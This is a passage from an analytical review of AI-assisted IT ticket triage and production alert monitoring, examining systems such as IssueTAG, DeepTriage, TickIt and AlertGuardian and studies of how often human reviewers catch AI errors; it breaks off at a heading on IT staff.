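After deployment, Softtech realised it needed a way to notice if the model got worse. It used change-point detection, a statistical method for finding days when the average of a series shifts. The method found three such days in the company's own accuracy figures: the mainframe move, the clerks' recovery from it and the launch of IssueTAG. It found none in the 17 months after the launch.

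To see how fast the method works, Aktas and Yilmaz simulated 200 days of accuracy figures, 1,000 times for each kind of decline. For the first 100 days, accuracy averaged 85% and varied from day to day with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. It then fell, either overnight or in a straight line over the next 100 days. The method detected every decline, after these average delays:

| Total fall in accuracy | Sudden fall | Gradual fall over 100 days |
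|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2.67 days | 31 days |
| 10 points | 1.84 days | 20 days |
| 15 points | 1.60 days | 16 days |
| 20 points | 1.33 days | 13 days |

The 31-day delay is less harmful than it looks, because a slow decline causes few errors at first. At 380 tickets a day, a gradual 5-point fall would misroute about 90 extra tickets in 31 days, while a sudden fall of the same size would misroute about 50 before an alarm, on average.

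Some of these detections were probably false alarms. The quickest detection of the gradual 5-point fall came after one day, when true accuracy had dropped by only 0.05 points. Measured accuracy normally varies by 2.5 points, so that alarm was almost certainly due to chance, although the simulation counts it as a success.

Aktas and Yilmaz do not report how many of the 1,000 runs ended this early, or how often the method raises an alarm when accuracy is steady. Such early alarms also lower the average, so a real gradual decline may take longer than 31 days to detect. The quiet 17 months are encouraging, but in daily use a run of bad days can trigger an alarm that disappears when the same method later analyses the full record. A provider can measure its own false-alarm rate by running the simulation with no decline.

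The simulation also assumes that each day's accuracy is known at once, but Softtech learns whether an assignment was right only when a team closes the ticket, which takes 2.61 days on average. Misrouted tickets probably take longer to close, so recent days probably look more accurate than they were. Suppose the model routes 83% of Monday's tickets correctly, and by Wednesday teams have closed 70% of the correctly routed tickets and 40% of the misrouted ones. Accuracy measured on the closed tickets would be about 90%. If true accuracy fell by 5 points, measured accuracy would fall by only about 3.

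Reassignments show routing errors sooner than closed tickets do, because staff often pass on a misrouted ticket long before anyone solves it. A provider could measure the share of tickets reassigned within 24 hours and later check it against the figures from closed tickets.

### Explanations for wrong assignments

Soon after the launch, support staff began phoning to ask why they had received certain tickets, especially ones meant for another team. Softtech responded with explanations generated by LIME, a tool that removes random words from a ticket, records how the model's choice changes and estimates which words mattered most. Staff saw the six most influential words, each with a weight for or against the chosen team.

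The 14 survey participants then rated 130 assignments, each with its explanation, from tickets they had handled in the previous week. IssueTAG had assigned 13 of these tickets incorrectly. Participants found the explanation helpful in 123 cases. They rated 109 of the 117 correct assignments as trustworthy or very trustworthy, but gave the same ratings to 10 of the 13 wrong ones. They were unsure about two of the other three and rated one untrustworthy. If staff had rechecked every assignment they did not trust, they would have caught three of the 13 errors.

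There were only 13 wrong assignments, so the true share that staff would trust could be anywhere from about 46% to 95%. No group rated the assignments without explanations, so it isn't clear whether the explanations made people more trusting. Aktas and Yilmaz suggest that the wrongly assigned tickets lacked the information needed to choose correctly, and that the participants would have made similar mistakes themselves. Automation bias could also account for the participants' trust. In either case, a list of influential words can't include information missing from the ticket.

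In the one error that a participant recognised, the ticket contained "telegram", a term the bank uses when it creates a credit account. The explanation showed that this word counted heavily against the chosen team, but it was the strongest evidence for the model's second choice, which was correct. Showing staff the top two teams side by side might therefore help them find errors, but Softtech had not tested this.

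A later study, *Using Screenshot Attachments in Issue Reports for Triaging* (Aktas and Yilmaz, 2022), reports that IssueTAG had made 301,752 assignments by November 2021. The model often missed information because it ignored attachments, which were mostly screenshots. Of the 41,042 reports from 2019 that the study examined, 68% had attachments. IssueTAG correctly assigned 80% of the reports with attachments and 88% of those without. People who attached a screenshot also wrote less, averaging 29 words instead of 41.

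In one case, the ticket named a screen that had never appeared in the training data, and the attached error message was a generic "page not found". The titles of the other open tabs in the screenshot showed that the fault came from the retail loan software. In an offline test, adding the text from screenshots raised accuracy on such tickets from 84.3% to 85.8%. A provider can also require a higher confidence score before the AI routes a short ticket with a screenshot.

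### DeepTriage at Microsoft Azure

*DeepTriage* (Pham, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that Microsoft began using on Azure in October 2017. Azure's incidents are spread over more than 10,000 teams, and nearly a third of customer-reported incidents went to the wrong team first. When an engineer wants to transfer an incident, DeepTriage combines the predictions of 16 models and suggests five teams. The engineer picks one, so a person approves the transfer before it happens.

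Junior engineers said the suggestions helped them find the right team. Senior engineers used the system just as often but were less enthusiastic. Many already knew where the incident belonged and clicked on the suggestion because it was quicker than searching the menu. A high acceptance rate can therefore reflect convenience and does not prove that the suggestions are good.

Microsoft trained the models on six months of incidents and tested them on another three days, with these F1 scores:

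| Incidents | Share of test set | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 82.95% |
| High severity | 7.07% | 86.88% |
| High severity, core services | 0.33% | 91.15% |
| Reported by customers | 2.17% | 76.38% |
| Reported by customers, high severity, core services | 0.03% | 71.49% |
| Passed on at least twice | 0.70% | 74.14% |

The paper's abstract gives scores of 76.3% to 91.3% for high-impact incidents, while the body gives 71.49% to 91.15%. The abstract seems to leave out the lowest-scoring group, serious faults that customers reported in core services. The score for that group may be very imprecise, because the group made up only 0.03% of the test set and Microsoft does not publish the number of incidents. But sending these incidents to the wrong team would be especially harmful.

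The overall F1 of 83% is not the share of incidents that DeepTriage sends to the right team. If only one of five suggestions can be correct, the usual formula gives an F1 of at most 33%, so Microsoft presumably used a different formula, which the paper does not explain. The paper calls the accuracy of the first suggestion alone "modest" and gives no figure.

That weakness exists because Microsoft tuned the system to include the right team among its five suggestions, which is enough when an engineer makes the final choice. Unattended routing has to use the first suggestion, and Pham and colleagues name that suggestion's accuracy as a key obstacle to full automation.

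Some teams got around this by writing their own rules, such as one that sends a particular error to a particular team. Their software applied the rules first and used DeepTriage's top suggestion only when no rule matched. This raised accuracy above 90%, according to Pham and colleagues, who do not report how many teams or incidents the figure covers.

The combined figure can also hide a weak model. Suppose the rules handle 60% of incidents and are right 99% of the time. Overall accuracy then reaches 90% even if the model is right on only about 77% of the rest. Since the rules handle the easy cases, a provider with a similar arrangement should measure the model's accuracy separately on the remaining cases.

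Incidents that several teams had passed on were harder to assign because the ticket often did not show which team should handle them. If many virtual machines lose their connection, the cause could be a network device, a power failure or a usage limit, and engineers have to run tests to find out. Even perfect predictions would not remove every transfer, because some internal teams have no direct contact with customers and their incidents have to pass through another team.

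Microsoft's paper on DeepTriage reports three results from daily use: the number of requests (more than 1,500 a day), the engineers' comments and the accuracy of the teams that added rules. It does not report whether DeepTriage shortened outages.

### TickIt at ByteDance

*TickIt* describes a system that decides when to alert a specialist while a customer is still talking to support staff. ByteDance's cloud platform, Volcano Engine, has used it since August 2024. A language model checks the conversation again after each new message because customers often mention the important detail late. If the model classifies the conversation as describing a serious problem, such as a system failure, a strong complaint or a loss of assets, the system alerts the relevant specialist.

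Between August and December 2024, TickIt processed 20,066 tickets and escalated 2,012 of them. Specialists could vote each alert up or down. They voted on 472 alerts, and about 81% of the votes were positive. Because more than three-quarters of the alerts received no vote, the true precision (the share of alerts that were justified) could be anywhere from 19% to 96%. It is probably well inside that range, and specialists could narrow the range by checking 100 alerts chosen at random.

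In the offline test, the best version had a precision of 0.818 and a recall of 0.912. All 160 test tickets came from alerts that TickIt had already sent and specialists had voted on, so recall here is the share of approved alerts that the tested version would also have sent. It does not account for any cases missed among the roughly 18,000 tickets that TickIt never escalated.

The test is also easy to pass. If about 81% of the 160 alerts were justified, as in the full set of votes, a system that escalated every ticket would have a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 1. Its F1 would be about 0.90, above the 0.862 that the paper's best version scored. To find out whether TickIt misses urgent tickets, ByteDance would need to check a random sample of the tickets it did not escalate. Even if a sample of 300 contained no urgent tickets, TickIt could have missed up to about 180.

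TickIt is also designed to avoid sending several alerts about one fault. It compares the summary of each new serious ticket with those of tickets already escalated, and links the new ticket to an existing alert if the summaries are similar enough. This saves work during an outage, when many customers report the same problem. But a wrong link can hide a second fault, so the specialist should be able to see and separate the linked tickets.

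### Offline tests of newer agents

Unlike a ticket classifier, which can only use what the customer has written, a conversational agent can ask for more information. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the British bank NatWest that questions customers and sorts their cases into fraud, scams and disputed payments. Missing information causes similar problems in IT tickets, although these are banking cases.

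The paper calls the agent "deployed", although the results come from tests. In about 3,000 simulated cases, language models played the customers, based on transcripts of real phone calls. The agent's accuracy was 20.0% to 30.6% higher than the bank's old phone menu's, depending on which model the agent used. When the bank's experts played the customers, the gain was 16.0%. Simulated customers may answer questions more clearly than people who have just lost money, so the gain with real customers could be smaller still.

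Javaji, Trabelsi and colleagues (2026) tested a more ambitious system, ASTRA, on 987 old fault tickets from Nokia's telecoms equipment. Like Microsoft's Triangle, ASTRA divides the work among several agents. One finds similar tickets, another reads the logs and a third searches the technical documents. The system then writes a report on the cause and the fix. Another language model scored each report from 0 to 5 against the one Nokia's engineers had written.

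The reports averaged 4.94 for clarity but only 2.63 for accuracy. About 60% identified at least the right general area of the fault, and 11.7% gave the exact cause or something close to it. Of the 396 least accurate reports, 271 attributed the fault to a plausible but wrong component. Such an error could send a service desk ticket to a neighbouring team, much as IssueTAG's errors did. Since nearly all the reports were clear and relevant, a reviewer could not find the wrong ones by the quality of their writing.

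In ASTRA, a second AI model reviews the draft reports and requests more evidence and revisions for up to five rounds, without seeing the engineers' answer. Among the 674 tickets that went through all five rounds, average accuracy fell from 2.72 to 2.63, while the reports became slightly more complete. Javaji and colleagues conclude that more rounds can't supply evidence the system lacks. ASTRA did worst on hardware faults, where only 32% of reports reached the right area, partly because it had no sensor readings or physical test results. All these scores came from one AI judge, and nobody had yet compared its ratings with those of human engineers.

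### When ticket history contains the wrong answer

Companies usually train and test triage systems on their own ticket history, which records what staff did with each ticket, even when they should have done something else.

DeepTriage learned to predict the first team to mitigate an incident, meaning to stop the harm to customers. But under Microsoft's internal policies, some teams mitigate incidents that are another team's responsibility. A model trained on these records learns to send similar incidents to the team that helped. If that team fixes the next one too, the prediction counts as correct in the records, and the responsible team may not hear about its own fault. Microsoft added a field to the incident record where engineers can name the responsible team separately from the team that mitigated the incident.

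Softtech treats the team that closes a ticket as the correct one. If two teams have to work on a fault in turn, the second usually closes the ticket, so an assignment to the first team counts as an error even when it was the right place to start. This understates IssueTAG's accuracy. Softtech also judges teams partly by how many tickets they close, and Aktas and Yilmaz argue that this makes staff record closures carefully. But the practice also gives teams a reason to keep misrouted tickets that they can fix, and these would count as correct assignments, overstating IssueTAG's accuracy.

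ByteDance's TickIt collects labels from the specialists who receive its alerts. It uses their votes directly, and if a specialist doesn't vote, it treats a click on the link to the customer's conversation as a sign that the alert was justified. It therefore labels a false positive as justified when a specialist clicks, finds nothing wrong and leaves without voting. Tickets that TickIt didn't escalate produce no such feedback, so retraining on these labels can reduce false positives but gives the model no examples of the urgent cases it missed.

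The effect of labelling errors on measured accuracy depends on whether the errors are random. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a perfect model will score only 90%. But if the errors follow a pattern, such as one team always covering for another, a model can learn the pattern and score 100% while sending 10% of tickets to the wrong place. More training data of the same kind will not fix this problem, and the usual accuracy check can't detect it.

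Like Microsoft, a service desk can add a field for the responsible team, which staff fill in when they close a ticket. The blind audit can also check the recorded team. If auditors disagree with the recorded team on 5% of tickets, the provider should correct those labels before treating a two-point rise in measured accuracy as an improvement.

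## False alarms and missed incidents in production monitoring

The systems at Softtech, Microsoft and ByteDance all start from an existing report. If no user reports a fault, staff usually learn of it only when monitoring software raises an alert. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and monitors detected incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. It separates services involving generative AI, such as Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access to GPT models, from the rest of Microsoft's cloud.

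| | Generative-AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |

In the generative-AI services, monitors raised false alarms more often than people did, while in the other services they raised them slightly less often. One reason may be that 45.9% of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from those for other kinds of service. The generative-AI services also had less variety in their monitors, with about 26 different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents, compared with 74 in the other services.

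Some AI failures are also hard for ordinary monitors to detect. In 14.5% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, the service returned no error even though the model gave poor or inappropriate answers or its content filter malfunctioned. A monitor that counts failed requests would record these requests as successes, so users often had to report the problems.

Monitors did better than people at routing. Of the generative-AI incidents that monitors reported, 9.3% had to change teams, compared with 14.3% of the incidents that people reported. Chen and colleagues point out that a monitor can put the name of the failing service in the ticket's title. But monitors catch the faults that engineers expected, which are probably easier to route, so the comparison doesn't show that software would route people's reports better.

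### What the incident records leave out

Chen and colleagues counted incidents in Microsoft's incident database that engineers had mitigated or resolved. Each incident either belonged to a generative-AI service or had a word such as "GPT" in its title. There were hundreds of thousands of them, though Microsoft withheld the exact number. An incident that nobody noticed has no record, so the percentages exclude it.

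Of every 1,000 recorded incidents in the generative-AI services, monitors reported about 549 real ones and people reported about 358. The rest were false alarms. If monitors missed everything that people reported, their recall on recorded incidents was 61%. If another 200 real incidents went unnoticed, recall would fall to 50%, but the study's figures would be the same. Recall could also be higher than 61%, because some users may have called just before a monitor fired.

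Capture-recapture can't estimate how many incidents went unnoticed here, because the study gives only one source per incident. A provider should therefore log every later alert and user report about an incident, even after staff have started work on it.

The small faults that monitoring detects and those that users report may overlap little. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compared failures on cloud companies' public status pages with failures that users reported on an independent site. The two sources overlapped for major failures but had little in common across all failures. Companies don't publish every small fault they know about, so this is only weak evidence about their internal monitoring.

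A high share of incidents reported by monitors can also be misleading. *Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023) reports that monitors detected 96.7% of incidents across 306 Microsoft services in 2022. Suppose monitors report 900 incidents and people report 100, so the monitors' share is 90%. If the monitors then raise 2,000 pointless incidents, their share rises to 96.7%, even though they found no more real faults. Some of Microsoft's services had monitors that continually raised low-priority incidents, but the paper doesn't report how much these affected the total.

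A provider can't compare its false-alarm rate with Microsoft's 11.0% unless it counts false alarms and incidents the same way. Ganatra and colleagues count an incident as a false alarm if no engineer investigated it, so a real problem that everybody ignored would count as one. Companies also define incidents differently. At Microsoft, a monitor that fires opens an incident directly. At Alibaba, according to *BSODiag* (2025), an alert only reports an anomaly, such as a busy processor, and an incident ticket combines related failures.

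### How gaps in coverage arise

*Intelligent Monitoring Framework for Cloud Services* (Srinivas, Husain and colleagues, 2024) examines 30,920 monitors across 791 Microsoft services, about 39 per service. Developers mostly create monitors by trial and error, based on what they know about a service, and add or change them after incidents. A service may therefore lack an important monitor until its first serious failure. It may also have several monitors for the same thing, which adds noise.

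Anticipating every failure is hard because the average service in the study relied on 43 others. More than half of the services monitored their success rate, capacity, availability and response time. Fewer than 5% monitored the quality of successful results, such as whether a web page displayed properly. An online shop that loads quickly but shows the wrong prices could therefore pass all four of the common checks. ChatGPT assigned the monitoring categories, and its F1 score for the quality category was only 0.74, so the 5% figure is approximate.

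Srinivas and colleagues propose recommending monitors that similar services already use. One simple version compared services by their components. At its most precise, 80% of the services it recommended for security certificate monitoring already had it, but it identified only 12% of the services that did. Engineers rated a later deep-learning version 4.27 out of 5 for usefulness. Both versions learn from existing monitors, so neither is likely to suggest a check that no service has.

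Ganatra and colleagues analysed 579 repairs that engineers made to monitoring after serious incidents. In more than 40% of cases there had been no relevant monitor, and in another 30% the monitor had faulty logic or lacked the data it needed. About 27% of the missed incidents led to outages or affected customers. The study included only completed repairs with a postmortem, so its figures exclude gaps that nobody had discovered or fixed. It also counted an incident as missed if a different monitor caught it only after significant harm.

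The same problem occurs with newer AI services. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a language model that began writing longer answers, which used more storage and made users wait. The answers were valid and no alert covered their length, so the team noticed only three weeks later, while reviewing a backlog of support tickets. The example combines several companies' experiences, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

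A monitor can also stop working. *Failures and Fixes* (2020) found that companies seem to test their monitoring tools less than the systems they monitor, and often have no backup for them. A broken monitor and a healthy service both produce no alerts. A provider can tell them apart by having each monitor send a regular test signal and paging someone if the signal doesn't arrive.

### Recurring faults in alert rules

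Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems*, analysed more than 4 million alerts that 2,010 rules at Huawei Cloud produced over two years. They looked for rules whose alerts took longest to handle and for hours with more than 200 alerts in one region. They also read incident reports and surveyed 18 on-call engineers. They identified six recurring faults:

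- Unclear names: a title such as "Instance x is abnormal" doesn't tell the engineer what is wrong.
- Misleading severity: an important alert waits because its level is too low, or a minor one takes up time because its level is too high. The right level can change when engineers update the system.
- Outdated rules: an alert fires when a processor is busy, although the service can now cope without any effect on customers.
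- Brief or flickering alerts: the alert clears itself almost at once, or keeps switching on and off.
- Repeating alerts: one rule fires again and again, sometimes for hours.
- Cascading alerts: a full disk stops a database from saving changes, and both the storage and database services raise alerts.

During one five-hour "alert storm", 200 rules produced 2,751 alerts. A single lowest-severity warning about the number of proxy processes made up around 30% of the alerts each hour.

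The study's method is good at finding noise, but it can't find a rule that should have fired and never did. The study also doesn't report how many of the 2,010 rules had each fault.

*AlertGuardian* found similar problems more recently in over 200 systems at a large internet company. More than 70% of these systems averaged at least 200 alerts a minute, and some produced tens of thousands of alerts a day without any failure. Engineers had written overlapping rules and set limits too low, in one case at 40% processor use. Nightly restarts also set off bursts of alerts.

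The company used a language model to propose 1,174 changes to its alert rules, and engineers accepted 375. They accepted 81% of the proposals to remove duplicate rules but only 11% of those based on time, such as ignoring an alert during a daily spike. AlertGuardian was designed to test each proposal on past alerts and confirm that the changed rules kept all known critical alerts. Engineers still rejected many proposals, which suggests that passing this test wasn't enough and that a person should still approve changes to alert rules.

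### Three ways to reduce alert volume

Deduplication combines repeats of the same alert. The software builds a key from selected fields, often the rule and the service, and checks whether an alert with that key is already open. If so, it adds one to a counter and doesn't notify anyone. Sending one notification per rule would have cut the Huawei storm from 2,751 alerts to 200. But if the key leaves out the machine's name, the software treats a failure on a second machine as a repeat of the first.

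Grouping combines different alerts that seem to share a cause. The software looks for alerts that occur close together in time, contain similar text or come from services that depend on each other. It puts them under one incident, often with the earliest alert at the top. At Huawei, engineers diagnose the source alert and set aside those that follow from it. Grouping works well when a full disk causes database errors, but an unrelated database fault at the same time could end up in the same group.

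Temporary suppression turns off notifications for a fixed period. Suppose a server restarts every night at two, and a rule silences its alerts until half past. If the server fails to restart, nobody hears about it for half an hour. Some software notifies people only when an alert begins, so they may not hear about it after the silence ends either. The software should therefore send any alerts that are still active at the end of the period as new ones.

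AlertGuardian replaces fixed rules with a model that learns which alerts are noise. It adds an artificial alert that fires every minute, and the model filters out real alerts that tend to occur alongside it, since these are almost always active. On one gaming platform, this cut daily alerts from 300,000 to about 15,000.

The company reports an F1 of 0.92 for keeping critical alerts. Recall would be lowest, about 85%, if precision were perfect, so the filter removes at most about 15% of the known critical alerts. The known critical alerts came from engineers' incident reports, so an alert about a failure that nobody reported would count as noise. Two older methods in the same study, one based on clusters and the other on time windows, removed more of the critical alerts.

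The model also replaces identifiers, such as the name of an individual software instance, with a common label. This improved its results in testing, but it could make a harmless alert from a test system look like an urgent one from a payment system. The company says its average repair time fell from 156 minutes to 21 after it introduced AlertGuardian. There was no comparison group, and the averages leave out incidents that nobody found.

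### A new fault merged into an old alert

In this invented example, a disk fills up at 09:00, the payment database can't save changes and one payment in ten fails. An alert pages the engineer on call. The alert's deduplication key contains only the service name and the rule, "payment errors".

At 09:35 the payment server's security key for contacting the card network expires, and every payment fails. The rule fires again, but the software finds an open alert with the same identifier, so it raises that alert's counter from seven to eight and pages nobody. At 09:45 the engineer frees some disk space, sees that the database has recovered and expects the remaining errors to clear. They don't, and a customer calls at 10:50, 75 minutes after the second fault began.

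The change in error messages from "disk full" to "key expired" could have revealed it sooner. Microsoft's monitors can attach a count of each error message to an incident, and Chen and colleagues describe a case in which these counts quickly showed that expired keys were the cause. The provider could set the software to page again when a new message becomes common, when the failure rate rises sharply or when an alert is still active ten minutes after a repair.

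Unless somebody separates the two faults afterwards, the provider's records will show one incident, which a monitor detected at 09:00. The second fault won't count as a missed case because it has no record of its own.

### What to log

Staff can check a suppressed or merged alert later only if the software keeps enough information about it:

| Record | What it lets staff check |
|---|---|
| The original alert, with machine names and error messages | Whether two "identical" alerts had different causes |
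| The rule or model version that hid it, and any score | Which other alerts the same rule or model hid |
| The alert or group it joined, and when | Whether a new fault began after the first |
| Who created the suppression rule, why, and when it expires | Whether the reason still applies |
| Measurements from before and after the alert | Whether the service was failing |
| Related tickets, calls and repairs | Whether users noticed a problem |

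An AI agent that dismisses alerts should leave the same record, along with the evidence it looked at.

Giving each blocking rule an expiry date is especially useful. Yang and colleagues found that engineers at Huawei had no clear way to measure whether a rule still worked and relied on their own impressions, so outdated rules were hard to spot. If every rule expires after, for example, three months, someone has to justify keeping it.

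Staff should be able to undo a merge, as with TickIt's linked tickets. According to *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* (2024), Microsoft's engineers identify similar incidents by hand when necessary and log the links between them, which keeps both records.

A simple random sample of alerts would contain mostly routine cases, as in a ticket audit. In a random sample of 300 alerts from the Huawei storm, around 90 would be the same proxy warning. A provider can instead pick rules at random, check a few alerts from each and weight the results. It also needs to keep detailed measurements until the audit. If audits are monthly but the software deletes these measurements after two weeks, reviewers won't be able to judge about half of the sample.

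### Surveys of alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention from handling too many alerts, especially harmless ones. Much of the research concerns security teams. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications on the subject and reports that analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on their tools' severity scores.

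In one cited example, a large security operation linked only about 0.01% of its daily alerts to real attacks. If analysts spent two minutes on each alert, they would spend about 333 hours reviewing alerts for each one linked to an attack. The 0.01% would not include attacks that nobody identified, and a service desk's alerts may include a much higher share of real problems.

In the Huawei survey, which is closer to IT operations, 17 of the 18 engineers said alert storms greatly tired them, and only four found the written procedures for handling alerts helpful. All ten with more than three years' experience said the procedures gave limited help. A survey of 18 people at one company can't show how common these views are elsewhere, but the answers suggest that writing more procedures would be a poor remedy for alert storms.

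Surveys can reveal habits that logs don't record, such as skimming a list without opening anything. They are much less useful for estimating missed incidents, because people don't know what was in the alerts they ignored. If analysts say they ignore two-thirds of their alerts, they may be missing incidents or just skipping repeats. An engineer who read only the first alert from each rule in the Huawei storm would have ignored 93% of the alerts, which would have been dangerous if any of the repeats came from a new fault. Surveys by companies that sell alert-reduction software need particular caution, since those companies benefit from high figures.

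Ndichu and colleagues suggest measuring the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, which a provider can calculate from its own logs. Ganatra and colleagues used a similar measure to find monitors that may need changing, selecting those for which fewer than 10% of incidents were investigated. A provider could ask its engineers which alerts they routinely ignore, compare their answers with the logs and audit a random sample of those alerts.

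## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Engineers can report which alerts they ignore, but not how many of those were real problems. To measure that, researchers have to give people cases with known answers, including some the AI got wrong, and record what share of the errors they catch. That share is d in the break-even rule for review, where the values used for d so far, 70% and 30%, were invented.

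*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws in software, distinguishes two kinds of failure. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a restart of the wrong server. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem the system did not flag, such as a payment fault in a ticket the AI ranked Normal. Omissions are a bigger concern in triage because missed cases tend to stay hidden.

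### Planted errors in phishing triage

The experiment closest to ticket triage tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) asked 167 security analysts to each classify 25 such emails as malicious or harmless. Bono randomly assigned 56 analysts to see the agent's verdicts and reasons and 52 to work without AI. The other 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with suspected phishing first, but did not know that an AI had sorted them.

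The agent had classified every email in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors by reversing some of its verdicts and attaching plausible reasons. Each queue held one phishing email the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email it had supposedly flagged.

| Planted error | Wrong answers with the agent's verdict | Wrong answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing email marked harmless | 46% | 17% |
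| Harmless email marked malicious | 54% | 48% |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdict were more than twice as likely to miss the planted phishing email. Each analyst saw only one, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 percentage points, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference for false alarms was not significant, and Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's verdicts that an email was malicious. That is reasonable, although the data are also compatible with a 25-point increase in errors.

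Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless without showing them to an analyst. In the trial, 54% of analysts caught the planted phishing email although the agent had judged it harmless. Bono still argues that the trial supports closing such emails automatically, because analysts mostly agree with the agent. If the agent flags 80% of phishing emails, as in the trial, and analysts confirm 88% of those, checking only flagged emails finds about 70% of all phishing. Checking the rest too raises this to about 81% (0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.54).

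The extra 11 points take a lot of work. Analysts with the agent spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless email (the paper's table is labeled in seconds, but the totals add up only in minutes). If one in 20 cleared emails is phishing, they would spend about 67 minutes and wrongly flag about five harmless emails for each phishing email they found. That time is still worth spending if it prevents the theft of an administrator password.

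Phishing reports resemble tickets because both start with a worried user. But the analysts were outside recruits completing a survey, and Microsoft was testing its own product. The analysts also saw a verdict on every email. When software suppresses an alert, reviewers never see it, so they can't catch the alerts it suppresses by mistake.

### False alarms, silence and rare errors

False alarms and missed problems affect people's behavior differently. If most of a monitor's alarms are false, people respond to them slowly or not at all, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are a common reason people stop using automation. If the monitor often misses problems, people stop assuming that no alarm means no problem and check for themselves.

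If a provider makes its alert filter stricter, engineers get fewer false alarms and take the remaining alerts more seriously. But the filter also hides more real faults, and engineers have little reason to suspect this because they seldom hear about suppressed alerts.

The phishing results fit this pattern. Bono told the analysts that the agent's malicious verdicts were 80% correct and its harmless verdicts 95% correct, and they accepted the harmless ones too readily. But the trial did not vary these rates, so it can't show that they caused the difference.

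In laboratory searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of bags, people miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one. They give up sooner and more readily answer "nothing there". In the phishing trial, 20% of the emails were malicious, compared with about 12% in Microsoft's live sample, and one in 20 verdicts of "harmless" was wrong. At the hypothetical provider, about one unreviewed ticket in 100 is an urgent one that the AI ranked as routine. Its reviewers would probably catch fewer than 54% of these, but searching a picture is too different from reading a ticket for the laboratory results to give an exact figure.

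### Experts who abandon a right answer

Medicine has more experiments on this than IT does. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task after a two-week break with an AI's estimates on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on many of the others.

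An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone followed it to a right one. The experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points without AI to 12 with it. The countdown did not make the changes from right to wrong more frequent, but the average error in those cases was 28 points with the countdown and 19 without.

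The 7% figure is 38 reversals out of 560 assessments, which include those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The rate among cases where the AI could mislead must therefore be higher. However, some of the 38 reversals may be chance, because no group repeated the task without AI. An expert's estimate could move from 27% to 23% over two weeks, crossing the cutoff, without any advice.

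The rate at which AI errors mislead reviewers depends heavily on which cases are counted. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians could then revise each answer after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of them, which is 35% of the cases where this could happen but only 2% of all 736 cases.

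*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

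Like the phishing analysts, people labelling medical images had trouble catching false all-clears. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people labelled images with an AI's help. Judged against the original labels, they seemed to accept both false alarms and false all-clears from the AI. After an independent check of the labels, every remaining case of over-reliance was a person agreeing with the AI that nothing was wrong when disease was present.

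These tasks differ from service desk work. A pathologist has little information beyond the image, whereas a service desk agent who doubts a ticket's priority can phone the user, which may make errors easier to catch. But the participants knew they were in a study, and agents checking their two-hundredth ticket of the week may be less careful.

### Explanations for security analysts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested four ways to explain an AI's recommendations on simulated security alerts. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each triaged 16 alerts, four with each kind of explanation.

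| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would change the AI's answer | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence display with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The confidence display and the written reason had the worst results when shown separately and the best when shown together, which is odd. Each row covers 96 decisions by the same 24 people, so another group might produce a different order. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, also advises caution because of the small sample.

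The task is close to alert triage, but the experiment can't show whether explanations help people catch errors, because everyone was given an explanation and the paper doesn't report results separately for the alerts the AI got wrong. The best explanation style may only have persuaded people to accept good advice. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically, much as Softtech's staff trusted most of IssueTAG's wrong assignments.

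*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) separates results by whether the AI was right, for 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two leading answers ("top-2 assistance") raised their accuracy by 17 points on questions the AI had answered correctly. Where the AI was wrong, the gain was 5 points and could be due to chance. A service desk that shows staff two candidate teams for each ticket may therefore catch fewer errors than hoped.

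### IT staff

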